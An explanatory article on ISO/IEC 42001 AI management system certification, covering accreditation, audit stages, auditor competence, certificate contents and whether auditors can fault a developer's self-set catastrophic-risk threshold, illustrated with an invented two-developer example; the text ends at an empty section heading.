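# What certification audits can show when the audited organisation sets its own risk criteria

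## What is an accredited certificate, and who sets the risk criteria behind it?

An accredited certificate is a written statement by an independent auditing organisation that another organisation runs some part of its work according to a published standard. Such certificates have long covered quality control and environmental protection. A standard for artificial intelligence, ISO/IEC 42001, has also existed since December 2023. CEPA, a policy institute, lists AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM among the companies certified to it.

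The standard requires a management system, meaning the policies, objectives and processes by which an organisation directs one aspect of its work. A management system for AI has to include risk criteria, which the organisation writes itself and uses to separate acceptable from unacceptable risks. An outsider who uses the certificate as evidence about danger therefore needs to know who checked what and who decided how much danger was acceptable.

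### Who vouches for what

The chain starts with the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which writes standards through committees of experts. It develops information technology standards jointly with the International Electrotechnical Commission, which is why their names begin with "ISO/IEC". ISO does not check who follows its standards or issue certificates, and it does not let anyone use its logo in connection with a certificate. The common phrase "ISO-certified" therefore wrongly suggests that ISO did the checking.

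A certification body audits the organisation (the client, which also pays for the audit) against the standard and, if satisfied, issues the certificate. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the field's official vocabulary, classes a certificate as an "attestation", a statement that the fulfilment of specified requirements "has been demonstrated". Somebody has to set those requirements before the audit begins, or the auditor would not know what evidence to collect. A note to the definition says that this assurance is not, of itself, a contractual or legal guarantee. The certification body thus vouches that the client's management system met the standard's requirements within the scope of certification, meaning the activities, products, services and sites that the certificate covers.

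An accreditation body, usually a national one, checks the certification body. CEPA reports that in January 2026 the UK Accreditation Service accredited the British Standards Institution, the first certification body it had approved to issue ISO/IEC 42001 certificates under its scheme. The UK service vouched for the institution's competence, impartiality and consistency as an auditor, but gave no opinion of any AI developer the institution might go on to audit. Accreditation bodies also follow written rules, which are set out in ISO/IEC 17021 for certifiers of management systems in general and, since 2025, in ISO/IEC 42006 for certifiers of AI management systems. Their international association, long known as the International Accreditation Forum (IAF), merged with a sister body in 2026 to form the Global Accreditation Cooperation.

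ISO's *How to become a certification body* lets each certification body decide whether to seek accreditation, and ISO elsewhere cautions that a body without it is not necessarily disreputable. But without accreditation, a certificate's reader has only the certification body's own word that it knows how to audit.

The client supplies the policy, the records, the scope and the risk criteria, and its own managers approve the residual risk, which is the risk that remains after controls. The reader of the certificate, who may be a corporate customer, an insurer, a government official or somebody living near the plant, has to rely on everyone else involved. Anyone can use a public database, IAF CertSearch, to confirm that a certificate and the accreditation behind it are valid. This check is worthwhile because false claims of certification do occur, but a genuine certificate can still be based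 on risk criteria that the reader would reject.

### First, second and third parties

The standard classification of audits is based on the auditor's relation to what is being audited. An AI developer that examines its own risk process performs a first-party audit, even if it hires a consultant to do the work under its control. A bank that plans to use the developer's model and sends its own people to inspect performs a second-party audit, because it has a user's interest in the result. Certification is by definition a third-party audit, done by a body that is independent of the developer and has no user's interest in the result.

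The requirements of ISO 14001, the standard for environmental management systems, are the same whoever checks conformity. Its third edition, ISO's *Environmental management systems* (2015), lets an organisation show conformity by declaring it, by asking customers or another outside party to confirm it, or by seeking certification. A third-party auditor adds independence, which is valuable because a company assessing itself has obvious reasons to be generous, but this doesn't make the requirements stricter. A customer with enough bargaining power, acting as a second-party auditor, can write a tighter risk limit into the contract and audit against that.

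### Certifying the management system, not the product

ISO/IEC 42001 certification applies to the management system, which is the organisation's way of running its AI work, and not to the AI system that customers use. The shared word "system" makes the two easy to confuse. For a smoke alarm manufacturer, a management system certificate would attest something about the people and procedures that make the alarms, whereas a product certificate would attest that the alarm met a specification.

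In a joint leaflet on ISO 22000, the food safety standard, IAF and ISO say that its requirements are for "management system certification" and not "product certification". They list the belief that certified companies will never have to recall products as a misunderstanding. They also say that a certified management system should give confidence that the organisation can consistently provide safe food. It is reasonable to infer from good procedures that the products are probably good, but the strength of that inference depends on how relevant the procedures are to the harm in question.

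IAF and ISO went further on environmental management. In their July 2009 communiqué, *Expected Outcomes for Accredited Certification to ISO 14001*, they said that accredited certification provides confidence in an organisation's ability to meet "its own environmental policy", which must include commitments to obey the law, prevent pollution and keep improving. They added that certification does not ensure optimal environmental performance, and does not necessarily indicate that the organisation will be able to prevent accidents. ISO publishes the standard and IAF is the accreditors' association, so neither had any reason to understate the value of certification.

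In 2019, a general document covering all ISO management system standards replaced that communiqué. According to a summary by Accredia, the Italian accreditation body, readers can expect a certified organisation to have a policy appropriate to the nature, scale and impacts of its activities, and to be addressing the risks associated with its context and objectives. "Appropriate" is open to interpretation, and whether an auditor may use that to object to a client's risk criteria is a separate question from who writes them.

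### Where the risk criteria come from

India has adopted ISO/IEC 42001 without changes, and the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024) prints the full text. Under clause 6.1.1 the organisation "shall establish and maintain AI risk criteria" that support four activities: "distinguishing acceptable from non-acceptable risks", assessing risks, treating them and assessing their impacts. "Shall" marks a requirement, so a developer with no risk criteria fails the clause. But the clause doesn't specify a level of risk, a unit for expressing it or a method for setting it. The organisation chooses its own acceptance threshold, the level above which a risk counts as unacceptable. A note refers to two companion standards for help in determining how much risk an organisation is "willing to pursue or retain". That amount may differ a good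 deal from what the people exposed to the risk would accept.

Note 5 to the same clause concerns what counts as a risk. ISO/IEC 42001 defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty", where an effect is any deviation from the expected, good or bad, so the definition covers both a missed sales target and a mass poisoning. According to the note, the definition allows "a broad vision of risk adaptable to any sector", and it is "the role of the organization" to adopt a vision suited to its own context. The organisation can, but does not have to, borrow a definition from the sector that will use its AI, and the note gives ISO/IEC Guide 51, a guide to safety in standards, as a possible source. Notes in ISO standards are explanations, not requirements, so Note 5 only describes a freedom that the clause already allows.

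The threshold then works its way through the rest of the management system:

1. The organisation analyses each risk and compares the result with its own criteria (clause 6.1.2).
2. It decides how to treat the risks and which controls, or safeguards, the treatment needs (clause 6.1.3). Annex A of the standard offers a reference list of controls, and the organisation may leave out any that its risk assessment finds unnecessary, provided that it writes down why.
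3. Its designated management approves the treatment plan and accepts the residual risk (also clause 6.1.3).

If the client sets a looser risk threshold at the start, fewer risks will call for treatment and there will probably be fewer controls, even if every step is properly documented. The client also sets the boundaries of the management system and decides which demands of affected people and other interested parties the system will address.

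The client's freedom to set its own risk criteria has limits. The Bureau of Indian Standards text requires the organisation to assess consequences for individuals and societies as well as for itself and, where applicable, to judge how likely they realistically are. A separate impact assessment must cover foreseeable misuse and feed into the risk assessment. The risk assessment process must be capable of "consistent, valid and comparable results", and the AI policy must include a commitment to meet applicable requirements, which would include legal ones. A developer that had never considered harm to the public would breach several clauses, but it is harder to fault from the text one that had considered such harm carefully, written it down and found a high level of it acceptable.

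*Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (Dhiman, 2026), which compares ISO/IEC 42001 with American guidance and European law, reaches much the same conclusion that the standard governs an organisation's processes, while the definition of unacceptable risk has to come from context, contract or, in the EU, law. The commitment to meet applicable requirements is therefore more important than it looks, because a client cannot set its threshold above a legal or contractual cap without breaking that commitment. Where no law or contract caps a risk, the standard does not supply a cap, and whether the criteria are strict enough for the people exposed depends on the client's own judgment.

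### An older design

This arrangement is older than ISO's standards for AI. The first edition of ISO 14001, ISO's *Environmental management systems* (1996), states in its introduction that the standard sets no absolute requirements for environmental performance beyond a commitment, in the organisation's policy, to comply with the law and to improve continually. Two organisations with similar activities "but having different environmental performance may both comply with its requirements". The second edition, ISO's *Environmental management systems* (2004), kept the sentence almost intact, stating that two such organisations "can both conform".

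The 2015 edition changed the wording so that the two organisations may differ in their legal and other obligations, policy commitments, technologies and "environmental performance goals, yet both can conform". The older sentence was about results, which can differ through bad luck or old equipment. The newer one allows the organisations to have different goals, which is much closer to having different risk criteria. A fourth edition replaced the 2015 one in April 2026, and ISO describes it as sharpening the standard without changing its purpose.

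ISO had decent reasons for setting no goals in ISO 14001. The US National Academies explain that ISO wanted a range of enterprises to be able to use the standard, and it is hard to imagine a single pollution figure that would suit both a print shop and an oil refinery. ISO also limited the standard to requirements that an auditor can check objectively. An auditor can more easily establish whether a company has a target and a programme for reaching it than whether the target is good enough.

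The consultancy Arthur D. Little (1996) raised this objection while ISO 14001 was still a draft. It warned managers that the standard's goal-setting process could "equally enshrine mediocre or ambitious" objectives, and that either would satisfy the certification requirements. In environmental management, mediocre objectives do limited damage where a regulator sets emission limits, because the certified policy must include a commitment to obey them. The same design is more vulnerable when no outside body has set a limit for the risk.

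### Two developers

In an invented example, Developer A and Developer B have built identical AI systems with the same safeguards, and their management systems differ only in one line of their risk criteria. That line sets the highest yearly chance of catastrophe the developer will accept, where catastrophe means harm on the scale of mass deaths or of people losing control of AI systems. The limit is 1 in 100 for Developer A and 1 in 1,000,000 for Developer B.

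The thresholds differ by a factor of 10,000. At a constant annual risk of 1 in 100, the chance of at least one catastrophe within ten years is about 9.6% (1 − 0.99¹⁰). At 1 in 1,000,000 a year, it is about 1 in 100,000.

Suppose such a chance can be estimated, which is a generous assumption, and both developers honestly estimate it at 1 in 1,000 a year. Developer A finds the risk ten times lower than its threshold and accepts it. Developer B finds the same risk a thousand times higher than its threshold, so it has to add safeguards, hold the system back or give it up. Each has compared its result with its own criteria, as clause 6.1.2 requires, and has the documents to show it.

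Both now apply to the same accredited certification body for an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate with the same scope. Can both receive one, and if so, what does a reader learn from either certificate about the chance of a catastrophe?

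## What do auditors examine, and what does the certificate state?

The certification body that receives the two developers' applications must follow the general rules for certifiers, ISO/IEC 17021-1, and the additional rules for AI, ISO/IEC 42006. Malaysia has adopted the general rules unchanged, and Standards Malaysia's *MS ISO/IEC 17021-1:2015* (2017) prints them in full. NABCB's *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), a checklist from India's accreditation body, lists the clauses of both standards side by side.

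The 2015 edition of ISO/IEC 17021-1 is still in use. NABCB's 2026 checklist relies on it, and in 2024 Singapore confirmed its identical version, Singapore Standards' *SS ISO/IEC 17021-1:2015(2024)* (2015), without changes. A related standard for inspection bodies got a new edition in March 2026, according to ANSI's *2026 Revision of ISO/IEC 17020*.

### What certification is supposed to demonstrate

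According to the introduction to ISO/IEC 17021-1, certification independently demonstrates that a client's management system "conforms to specified requirements", is "capable of consistently achieving its stated policy and objectives", and "is effectively implemented". For the two developers, the specified requirements are the clauses of ISO/IEC 42001. Effective implementation means that staff work the way the documents describe.

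The claim about policy and objectives is the easiest to misread, because the client sets them. If Developer A's objective is to keep the yearly chance of catastrophe below its own threshold, its management system only has to be capable of that. Developer B's system would have to be capable of meeting a far stricter threshold, but the introduction describes both systems in the same words. A system that is capable of meeting an objective may also still fail to meet it. Under clause 4.4.1, the client, not the certification body, is responsible for consistently achieving the intended results.

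The certification body sets the objectives of each audit, and clause 9.2.1.2 requires it to include these four:

1. Determine whether the management system conforms to the audit criteria, meaning the requirements against which the auditor judges it (the client's own documents are among them).
2. Determine whether the system is able to ensure that the client meets the laws, regulations and contracts that apply to it.
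3. Determine whether the system is effective enough for the client to reasonably expect to achieve its specified objectives.
4. Where applicable, identify areas for possible improvement.

According to a note on legal requirements, a certification audit "is not a legal compliance audit". The auditor checks whether the client has a reliable process for identifying and meeting its legal requirements, and how well that process has worked, but doesn't check every requirement or decide whether the client has broken any. Where the law limits a risk, the audit gives some assurance that the client takes the limit seriously, but rather less that the client has stayed within it.

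ISO/IEC 42006 adds audit objectives for AI management systems. According to NABCB, the auditor must determine that the system is effective and that the client has achieved the objectives it established, and must ensure that the client has identified the necessary controls based on its risk assessment. Asking whether the client has achieved its objectives is more demanding than asking whether it can reasonably expect to, but the client still sets those objectives.

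### Application

The client applies by telling the certification body what scope and standard it wants the certificate to cover, and by describing its sites, processes, staff, legal obligations and any outsourced processes. It must also disclose whether a consultant helped with the management system, and name the consultant. The certification body checks that it has enough information and the right competence, then accepts the application or declines it with reasons. If it accepts, the two sides sign a legally enforceable agreement, and the certification body draws up an audit programme for the full three-year cycle.

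ISO/IEC 42006 forbids a certification body from giving its ISO/IEC 42001 clients consulting on management systems for AI, information security, data protection or risk management. It also forbids the body from carrying out those clients' internal audits, whatever the service is called. The body could not, for instance, advise Developer A on its acceptance threshold and then audit the result.

Before the audit, the certification body must also ask whether the client will withhold any relevant information as confidential or sensitive. The examples in ISO/IEC 42006 are source code, raw data, and records about the design and effectiveness of controls. The certification body then decides whether it can audit the management system adequately without that material. If it can't, the audit must wait until the client grants access. This decision is important because AI developers keep much of their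 work confidential. An audit can go ahead without any source code if the certification body thinks the remaining material is enough.

### Stage 1: is the client ready?

The initial audit has two stages. In stage 1 the auditors review the client's documents, talk to its staff and look at conditions on site. They check that the client understands the standard and is carrying out the internal audits and management reviews it requires. The *ISO 42001 Client Information Note* from LRQA, a certification body, describes a visit before stage 2 that usually lasts two days. The visit includes a review of the business context and strategic direction with top management, to make sure that the management system is in line with "business objectives".

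Stage 1 produces a written report on whether the client is ready for stage 2, including any areas of concern that could become nonconformities in stage 2. A nonconformity is a finding that the client does not fulfil a specific requirement. The certification body must allow for the time the client needs to resolve these concerns, and it may postpone or cancel stage 2.

So the client gets a warning before the main examination. It also agrees the dates and learns the auditors' names in time to object to any of them. The client provides a guide for each auditor unless it and the team leader agree otherwise, and the audit team has to make sure that guides don't interfere. These arrangements are sensible if the aim is to help organisations conform to a standard, but they make the initial audit a poor way to catch a client that behaves differently when nobody is visiting.

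### Stage 2: does the client do what it says?

In stage 2, the auditors visit the client's sites to evaluate how it has put the management system into practice and whether the system is effective. They gather evidence about every requirement of the standard, and about how the client measures its performance against its objectives, controls its operations, audits itself and meets its legal and contractual duties. For AI management systems, ISO/IEC 42006 adds the objective of confirming that the client "adheres to its own policies, objectives and procedures".

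The auditors must use interviews, observation of work and reviews of records. At Developer A, an auditor might pick one risk from the register, find its estimate, check that somebody compared the estimate with the threshold, look for the manager's approval of the residual risk and then ask an engineer to show how a safeguard works. The required methods don't oblige the auditor to test the AI system itself or redo the estimate, but the list is open-ended, so an auditor could do more.

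Auditors also check only a sample of the evidence. A note to clause 4.4.2 says that any audit relies on sampling and is therefore "not a guarantee of 100 % conformity with requirements". If 5% of a developer's risk records break its own procedure and an auditor draws 20 at random, the chance that all 20 look fine is about 36% (0.95²⁰). With 60 records, it falls to about 5%. But if only one record in 1,000 is faulty, a sample of 20 will miss the problem about 98% of the time. Auditors don't have to choose at random, and a good one will pick the records that matter most, which improves the odds. Even so, sampling is much better at detecting frequent lapses than rare ones, and a single rare lapse may be what matters when the risk is catastrophic.

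If the evidence suggests an immediate and significant risk, for example to safety, the team leader must report it to the client and, if possible, to the certification body. The audit's plan or scope may then change, or the audit may end (clause 9.4.3.2). The clause does not mention warning a regulator or the people in danger. Under the confidentiality rules, the certification body would normally need the client's written consent to warn them, unless the law required disclosure.

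### Findings and decision

An auditor must record each nonconformity against a specific requirement and set out the evidence for it. A major nonconformity affects the management system's capability to achieve its intended results, and a minor one does not. If Developer A had forgotten to date one of its risk assessments, the auditor would probably call that minor. If nobody at Developer A had ever compared its risk estimates with its risk criteria, that would probably be major. Several minor nonconformities about the same requirement can together count as a major one.

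Auditors may also record opportunities for improvement, but they may not record a nonconformity as one. They may not suggest the cause of a nonconformity or its solution, because that would make them consultants. They must tell the client about any inconsistencies between the client's policy, objectives and targets. If the client and the auditors can't agree on a finding, the disagreement is recorded.

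The client gets the audit report, which includes the findings, a statement on the conformity and effectiveness of the management system, a conclusion on whether the scope is appropriate and a disclaimer about sampling. People who took no part in the audit then decide whether to grant the certificate, using the report, the client's corrections and the audit team's recommendation.

The certification body must verify that the client has corrected every major nonconformity before granting the certificate. If it can't do so within six months of the end of stage 2, it must repeat stage 2. For minor nonconformities, it only has to accept the client's plan for correcting them. A newly certified organisation may therefore still have several minor nonconformities that it has promised to correct.

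### Surveillance and recertification

The certificate lasts three years, and auditors carry out a surveillance audit at least once in each calendar year before recertification. The first must take place within 12 months of the certification decision. Surveillance audits don't have to cover the whole management system, but the auditors must review the client's internal audits, its handling of complaints, its progress on earlier nonconformities, any changes, and the system's effectiveness in achieving the client's objectives. The team leader's positive conclusion is enough to maintain the certificate, and nobody else has to make a new decision.

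In the third year, a recertification audit covers all the requirements again and reviews the client's performance over the whole cycle. Before the certificate expires, the certification body must complete this audit and verify that the client has corrected any major nonconformity. A successful audit leads to a new three-year certificate.

Between annual visits, a certified AI developer must tell the certification body without delay about anything that may affect its management system's ability to keep meeting the standard. The examples in ISO/IEC 17021-1 include new owners, new key managers, new sites and major changes to processes. A much more capable new AI model isn't among them, but it might well qualify if the existing procedures couldn't cope with it. The certification body can also audit at short notice or unannounced to investigate a complaint or respond to a change.

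If a client persistently or seriously fails to meet the requirements, or refuses the audits, the certification body must suspend the certificate. A suspension usually lasts no more than six months. If the client hasn't resolved the problem by the deadline, the certification body withdraws the certificate or removes the failing parts from its scope.

### Who the auditors are

Before ISO/IEC 42006, certification bodies had only general rules on how much an auditor of AI management should know about AI. The new standard is spreading quickly through the accreditation system. The American accreditation body ANAB lists it among the requirements for certifiers in *ISO/IEC 42001 Artificial Intelligence Management Systems*. Japan adopted it in August 2026 as JSA's *JIS Q 42006:2026* (2026), and a draft European version, CEN's *prEN ISO/IEC 42006* (2026), was open for comment until October 2026.

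The clauses that NABCB reproduces require each auditor to have:

- professional education or training equivalent to university level;
- at least four years of full-time work in information technology or data protection, and at least one year related to AI systems;
- at least 24 hours of training that covers audits of AI management systems;
- experience, gained in the last five years, of at least ten audit days or three management system audits.

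A team leader needs more, including supervised experience of ISO/IEC 42001 audits. Few people had any when the standard came out, so participation in three information security audits may temporarily replace participation in three ISO/IEC 42001 audits. This concession lasts two years. JSA's *JIS Q42006*, the draft of the Japanese version, counts them from the year after publication, so the concession would end at the close of 2027. Until then, a reader can't assume that an audit's leader has had much practice with AI management systems.

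As a group, the auditors must also know about risk management, impact assessment, data quality, bias, machine learning and all the controls in Annex A of ISO/IEC 42001. They must be able to trace signs of incidents with serious negative effects on people back to the relevant part of the management system. The competence clauses don't mention catastrophic risk or tests for dangerous capabilities. Each auditor must know the risks of the client's business sector, however, and for a developer of the most capable AI, a certification body could reasonably read that as including catastrophic risk, but it would have to decide this itself. One year of AI-related work is a sensible minimum for checking whether a company follows its procedures, but probably not enough to challenge a developer's estimate of a risk that even specialists find hard to assess.

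### How long they get

ISO/IEC 42006 (ISO, 2025) has a binding annex on audit time, followed by an annex of worked examples and a template for certificates. *Calculating Headcount for ISO/IEC 42001 Audits*, by the audit firm Sensiba, gives a table of auditor days (one auditor working for one day) that the firm attributes to the standard. The number of days depends on how many people, counted as full-time equivalents, work on AI within the scope, and on whether the client produces, develops, provides or only uses AI.

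Suppose Developer A has 100 such people and fills several of these roles. Sensiba's table gives 16 auditor days for the initial audit, or eight working days for a team of two. The Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process* says surveillance audits take a third as long, or about 5.3 auditor days each. The certification body would spend roughly 27 auditor days on the initial audit and two surveillance audits before recertification (16 + 2 × 5.3).

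A similar client with 10 people would need 6.5 days. A client with ten times as many people therefore gets only about two and a half times as much auditing, and the time per person falls from 0.65 days to 0.16. Auditors see a smaller share of the larger client's work, which isn't unreasonable, since larger clients may repeat the same processes across many teams.

The table has no column for how much harm the AI could do. ISO/IEC 17021-1 does require the certification body to consider the risks of the client's products and activities when it sets the audit time, so a dangerous system could justify a longer audit. The acceptance threshold does not directly affect the audit time, so Developers A and B, with identical AI systems and the same number of staff, would both start from 16 days.

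Certification bodies sometimes look for ways to spend less time on audits. European Accreditation's *Question 48.4 Audit time determination to ISO/IEC 20000-6* (2024) deals with a certification body's audits of IT service management, not AI. The body's calculation tool cut audit time by the permitted maximum of 30% in 95% of cases. In one example, the tool combined reductions of 70% with an increase of 10% to get a cut of 60%, then lowered it to 30%. European Accreditation, the network of Europe's accreditation bodies, rejected this because reductions that systematically went so far past the limit were not credible. ISO/IEC 42006 lets a team divide the calculated time among its members but not reduce the total.

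### What outsiders get to see

Under clause 8.4, the certification body must keep all information about the client confidential, except what the client makes public and what the certification body has told the client in advance that it will publish. It may not disclose anything else to a third party without written consent, unless the law or the rules of certification require it. An outsider can find out on request whether a certificate is valid, who holds it, and its standard, scope and location. In exceptional cases, the client can have some of these details restricted, for example for security reasons.

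Confidentiality makes developers more willing to open their records to auditors. But it also means that a reader of the certificate can't see the audit report, the number of nonconformities or the risk criteria unless the client chooses to share them. If a member of the public complains about a certified client, the certification body must consider how effective the management system is, but it decides together with the client and the complainant how much of the outcome to make public.

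The certificate itself is a short document. Clause 8.2.2 requires it to show:

- the client's name and location;
- the dates on which it takes effect and expires;
- an identification code;
- the standard and its edition;
- the scope, by type of activity, product and service;
- the name, address and mark of the certification body.

ISO/IEC 42006 also requires the certificate to include a signature, a statement that it does not authorise the labelling of products, processes or services, and the version of the client's statement of applicability, which lists the controls the client has chosen and justifies leaving out the others. The certificate need not list these controls itself, so a reader who wants to know which ones the client left out must ask for the statement of applicability, and the client may refuse.

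These items don't include the client's acceptance threshold or its residual risk. If both developers passed, their certificates could be identical except for the names, codes, dates and document versions, so a reader couldn't tell from the certificates which developer has the looser threshold.

Clause 8.3 limits how the client may advertise its certification. The client may not put the certification mark on a product or its packaging, or use the mark in any way that could suggest the product conforms to a standard. A written statement on packaging is allowed if it names the client, the type of management system, the standard and the certification body, and doesn't imply that the product itself is certified. The ban on misleading uses of the mark also applies to products without packaging, such as AI models. A developer may announce on its website that it has a certified AI management system,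 but it may not call its chatbot "ISO/IEC 42001 certified". The certification body has to act against misuse and can demand a correction, suspend or withdraw the certificate, publicise the violation or go to court.

A developer that wants a certification mark on the AI system itself needs product certification, and certifiers follow a separate standard for that, ISO/IEC 17065. ISO (2025) allows a product certification scheme to include ISO/IEC 42001 certification. Someone would still have to write the requirements for the AI system, including any limit on the risk it may pose.

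## May an auditor reject the client's risk criteria as too lax?

For the most part, an auditor cannot reject a client's risk criteria as too lax. The auditor can fault them on several other grounds, but the rules offer no basis for a nonconformity based only on the acceptance threshold being too high for the people exposed. A bolder auditor could cite some phrases in ISO/IEC 42001 and ISO/IEC 17021-1, but these give much stronger grounds for challenging how a client estimates its risks than how much risk it accepts.

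### Five questions about the same criteria

An auditor looking at Developer A's risk criteria could ask five questions, and a yes to one doesn't settle the others.

| Question | Can a "no" lead to a nonconformity? | Main basis in ISO/IEC 42001 |
|---|---|---|
| Do risk criteria exist? | Yes | 6.1.1 |
| Has the client documented and approved them? | Mostly | 6.1.2, 6.1.3, 7.5 |
| Are they consistent with the client's policy? | Yes | 6.1.2 a |
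| Does the client apply them? | Yes | 6.1.2 e, 6.1.3, 8.2 |
| Are they strict enough for the people exposed? | Not on that ground alone | None |

Even an auditor who checks only whether risk criteria exist can reject some as too lax. The criteria have to help the client tell acceptable risks from unacceptable ones, so a threshold of 100% would fail, since no risk could exceed it. But very lax criteria can still pass. Developer A's threshold of 1 in 100 a year counts as a criterion because it would rule out a risk of 1 in 20.

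The Bureau of Indian Standards text requires the client to keep documented information about its risk assessment process. Since that process compares results with the risk criteria, an auditor would expect to find the criteria there. Managers must approve the residual risk, but no clause requires separate approval of the threshold. Clause 7.5.2 requires the client to ensure appropriate "review and approval for suitability and adequacy" when it creates or updates a document, but the client chooses the reviewer and so judges the adequacy of its own document.

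An auditor has stronger grounds to object when the risk criteria conflict with the client's own policy. Under clause 6.1.2 a, the risk assessment process must be "informed by and aligned with" the AI policy and AI objectives. Suppose Developer A promises in its policy never to accept a yearly chance of catastrophe above 1 in 10,000, but uses a threshold of 1 in 100 in its risk assessments. An auditor could record that mismatch as a nonconformity. Developer A could then tighten the threshold or weaken the policy, and the auditor is not allowed to tell it which to do. A developer that promises little in its policy is less likely to contradict it, so a cautious legal department has a reason to keep the policy vague.

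Checking whether the client applies its criteria is ordinary audit work, and it is where auditors have the strongest grounds for objecting. Objecting is harder when the client changes the criteria. Suppose Developer A starts the year with a risk threshold of 1 in 1,000. In June its estimate of the risk rises to 1 in 200, and in July its managers raise the threshold to 1 in 100. Clause 6.3 requires the client to make changes to the management system "in a planned manner", so an auditor can ask for the plan and the approvals. If Developer A has both, the auditor has little basis for objecting. The policy must include a commitment to continual improvement, but that commitment is to improving the management system, and a developer could argue that a threshold its staff can meet is an improvement.

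### The narrow reading

Under the narrow reading, an auditor may ask the first four questions in the table but must leave the fifth to somebody else. This reading is based on two clauses of ISO/IEC 17021-1 and a gap in ISO/IEC 42001.

Under clause 9.2.1.4, the audit criteria include the requirements of a defined normative document and "the defined processes and documentation of the management system developed by the client". For Developer A, these are ISO/IEC 42001 and Developer A's own documents, including the line that sets the limit at 1 in 100. The auditor therefore assesses the client partly against what the client has written. This makes sense for most purposes, because a company that ignores its own procedure has a problem whatever the procedure contains, and an outsider would want the auditor to notice.

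Clause 9.4.5.3 requires the auditor to record each nonconformity "against a specific requirement", with a clear statement of the fault and the objective evidence for it. An auditor who thought the limit of 1 in 100 far too lax could easily document the limit. But the finding also needs a requirement that the client has failed to fulfil, and ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't require any particular threshold.

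Other parts of ISO/IEC 17021-1 support the same conclusion. Under clause 4.2.3, certification decisions must be based on objective evidence of conformity or nonconformity, and an auditor's own view of tolerable risk is not evidence of either. (The principles in clause 4 are not requirements, but certification bodies should use them as guidance in situations the rules don't anticipate.) If a certification body refused Developer A a certificate because its threshold was too lax, Developer A could also appeal. People who had taken no part in the audit or the decision would have to handle the appeal, and they would presumably begin by asking which requirement Developer A had breached.

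Auditors are also banned from consultancy, which according to NABCB includes recommending "specific solutions or advice" on a client's AI management system or AI systems. An auditor who told Developer A to adopt 1 in 1,000,000 would probably break this ban. *EA/CC FAQs* (2018) collects consensus answers from the certification committee of European Accreditation, the accreditors' network. One answer deals with the similar problem of whether a certification body could carry out an energy audit for a client and also certify that client's energy or environmental management system. An energy audit involves identifying possible improvements and suggesting a programme for making them. The committee regarded that as partly consultancy, and the combination as an unacceptable threat to impartiality.

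The introduction to ISO/IEC 42001 suggests that the standard leaves the threshold open on purpose. It says that the document "avoids specific guidance on management processes" and mentions the need for an appropriate balance between governance and innovation. ISO/IEC 17021-1, which applies to certification bodies, shows that a standard can leave most of a threshold to the organisation and still rule something out. Clause 5.2.3 requires a certification body's top management to decide whether any residual risk from conflicts of interest is "within the level of acceptable risk". As in ISO/IEC 42001, the organisation judges what it can accept. But the clause also gives an example of a threat that is unacceptable whatever the certification body thinks, which is a request for certification from its own wholly owned subsidiary. ISO/IEC 42001 contains no equivalent example of an AI risk that no client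 may accept. Different committees wrote the two standards, so the contrast isn't conclusive evidence that the omission was deliberate.

The narrow reading has practical merits too. If auditors could reject a threshold because they disliked it, Developer A's result would depend on which auditor it got, and it could look for a lenient one. But under this reading, nobody in the certification process is responsible for checking whether the risk criteria are good enough. Accountants must consider whether criteria are suitable before they take on some kinds of assurance work, but ISO/IEC 17021-1 has no comparable step for a client's risk criteria.

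### The wider reading

A defender of the wider reading would argue that this understates what ISO/IEC 42001 requires. The standard calls for "valid" results, a "realistic" likelihood, attention to society and an "appropriate" policy, and an auditor who reads these terms in their ordinary sense should be able to stop a developer from accepting an outrageous risk. How much power the terms give the auditor depends on what each one applies to.

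#### Valid results and realistic estimates

Clause 6.1.2 b requires the client to design its risk assessment process so that repeated assessments "can produce consistent, valid and comparable results". The standard doesn't define "valid", but an estimate unrelated to the real risk would hardly count. An auditor may therefore ask where Developer A got its estimate of 1 in 1,000, who checked it, and whether another team would reach a similar figure. If a second assessment of the same AI system a month later gave 1 in 30, and nobody could explain the difference, the auditor could record that the process doesn't produce consistent results.

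The requirement that an assessment produce valid results is probably the auditor's most useful ground for objecting, because a developer can hide a great deal in an estimate. But the requirement doesn't cover the threshold, which isn't a result of the assessment. A thermometer can give a valid reading whatever temperature the doctor regards as a fever. A lax threshold also makes an error in the estimate less likely to affect the decision. Developer A's estimate could be almost ten times too low, and its decision to accept the risk would still follow from its own criteria.

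The client must also assess the "realistic likelihood" of each identified risk, though only "where applicable" (clause 6.1.2 d). A developer might reasonably say that nobody can put a realistic likelihood on an AI catastrophe. But Developer A has expressed its limit as a yearly probability, so without an estimate it could not make the comparison with that limit that clause 6.1.2 e requires.

#### Consequences for individuals and societies

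Clause 6.1.2 d also requires the client to assess the potential consequences for "the organization, individuals and societies". If Developer A's risk register described a catastrophe only as lost revenue and legal costs, an auditor would have a clear nonconformity to report. The impact assessment under clause 6.1.4, which feeds into the risk assessment, must also cover the public.

These duties are substantial, and they make it difficult for a developer to claim ignorance. Suppose that a catastrophe would kill a million people. A yearly chance of 1 in 100 then means an average of 10,000 deaths a year, while a chance of 1 in 1,000,000 means an average of one. An auditor could insist that Developer A had considered and recorded harm on that scale. But clause 6.1.2 d requires a developer only to assess consequences, not to keep them below some level, so a developer that recorded the 10,000 deaths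 and accepted them would comply.

#### What other people expect

The cleverest argument for the wider reading comes from the definitions. In the Bureau of Indian Standards text, an interested party is anyone who can affect a decision or activity, be affected by it, or perceive themselves to be affected by it. For a catastrophic risk, that is nearly everyone. A requirement is a "need or expectation that is stated, generally implied or obligatory", and "generally implied" covers what is customary between an organisation and its interested parties. People generally expect companies not to take a 1 in 100 chance each year of killing large numbers of them. On this argument, that expectation is a requirement, so Developer A has broken the commitment to meet applicable requirements that its AI policy must include.

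Clause 4.2 complicates this because it has the client determine which interested parties are relevant, which of their requirements are relevant, and "which of these requirements will be addressed through the AI management system". A note to the definition of "requirement" also distinguishes a *specified* requirement, one that somebody has stated, for instance in a document, from requirements in general. According to clause 4.1.2 of ISO/IEC 17021-1, certification aims to give confidence that a management system fulfils specified requirements. An expectation that nobody has stated may count as a requirement in ISO's vocabulary, but it isn't the kind that certification is meant to cover.

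Clause 4.2 still has some value to outsiders. A trade union or a city council could write to Developer A to demand a limit of 1 in 1,000,000. An auditor could then check whether Developer A had considered the demand. If Developer A agreed to address it through the management system, the auditor could hold it to that commitment in every later audit, and top management would have to consider changes in such expectations at each management review. If Developer A considered the demand and decided against it, the auditor would have no finding to record.

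#### An appropriate policy and an adequate system

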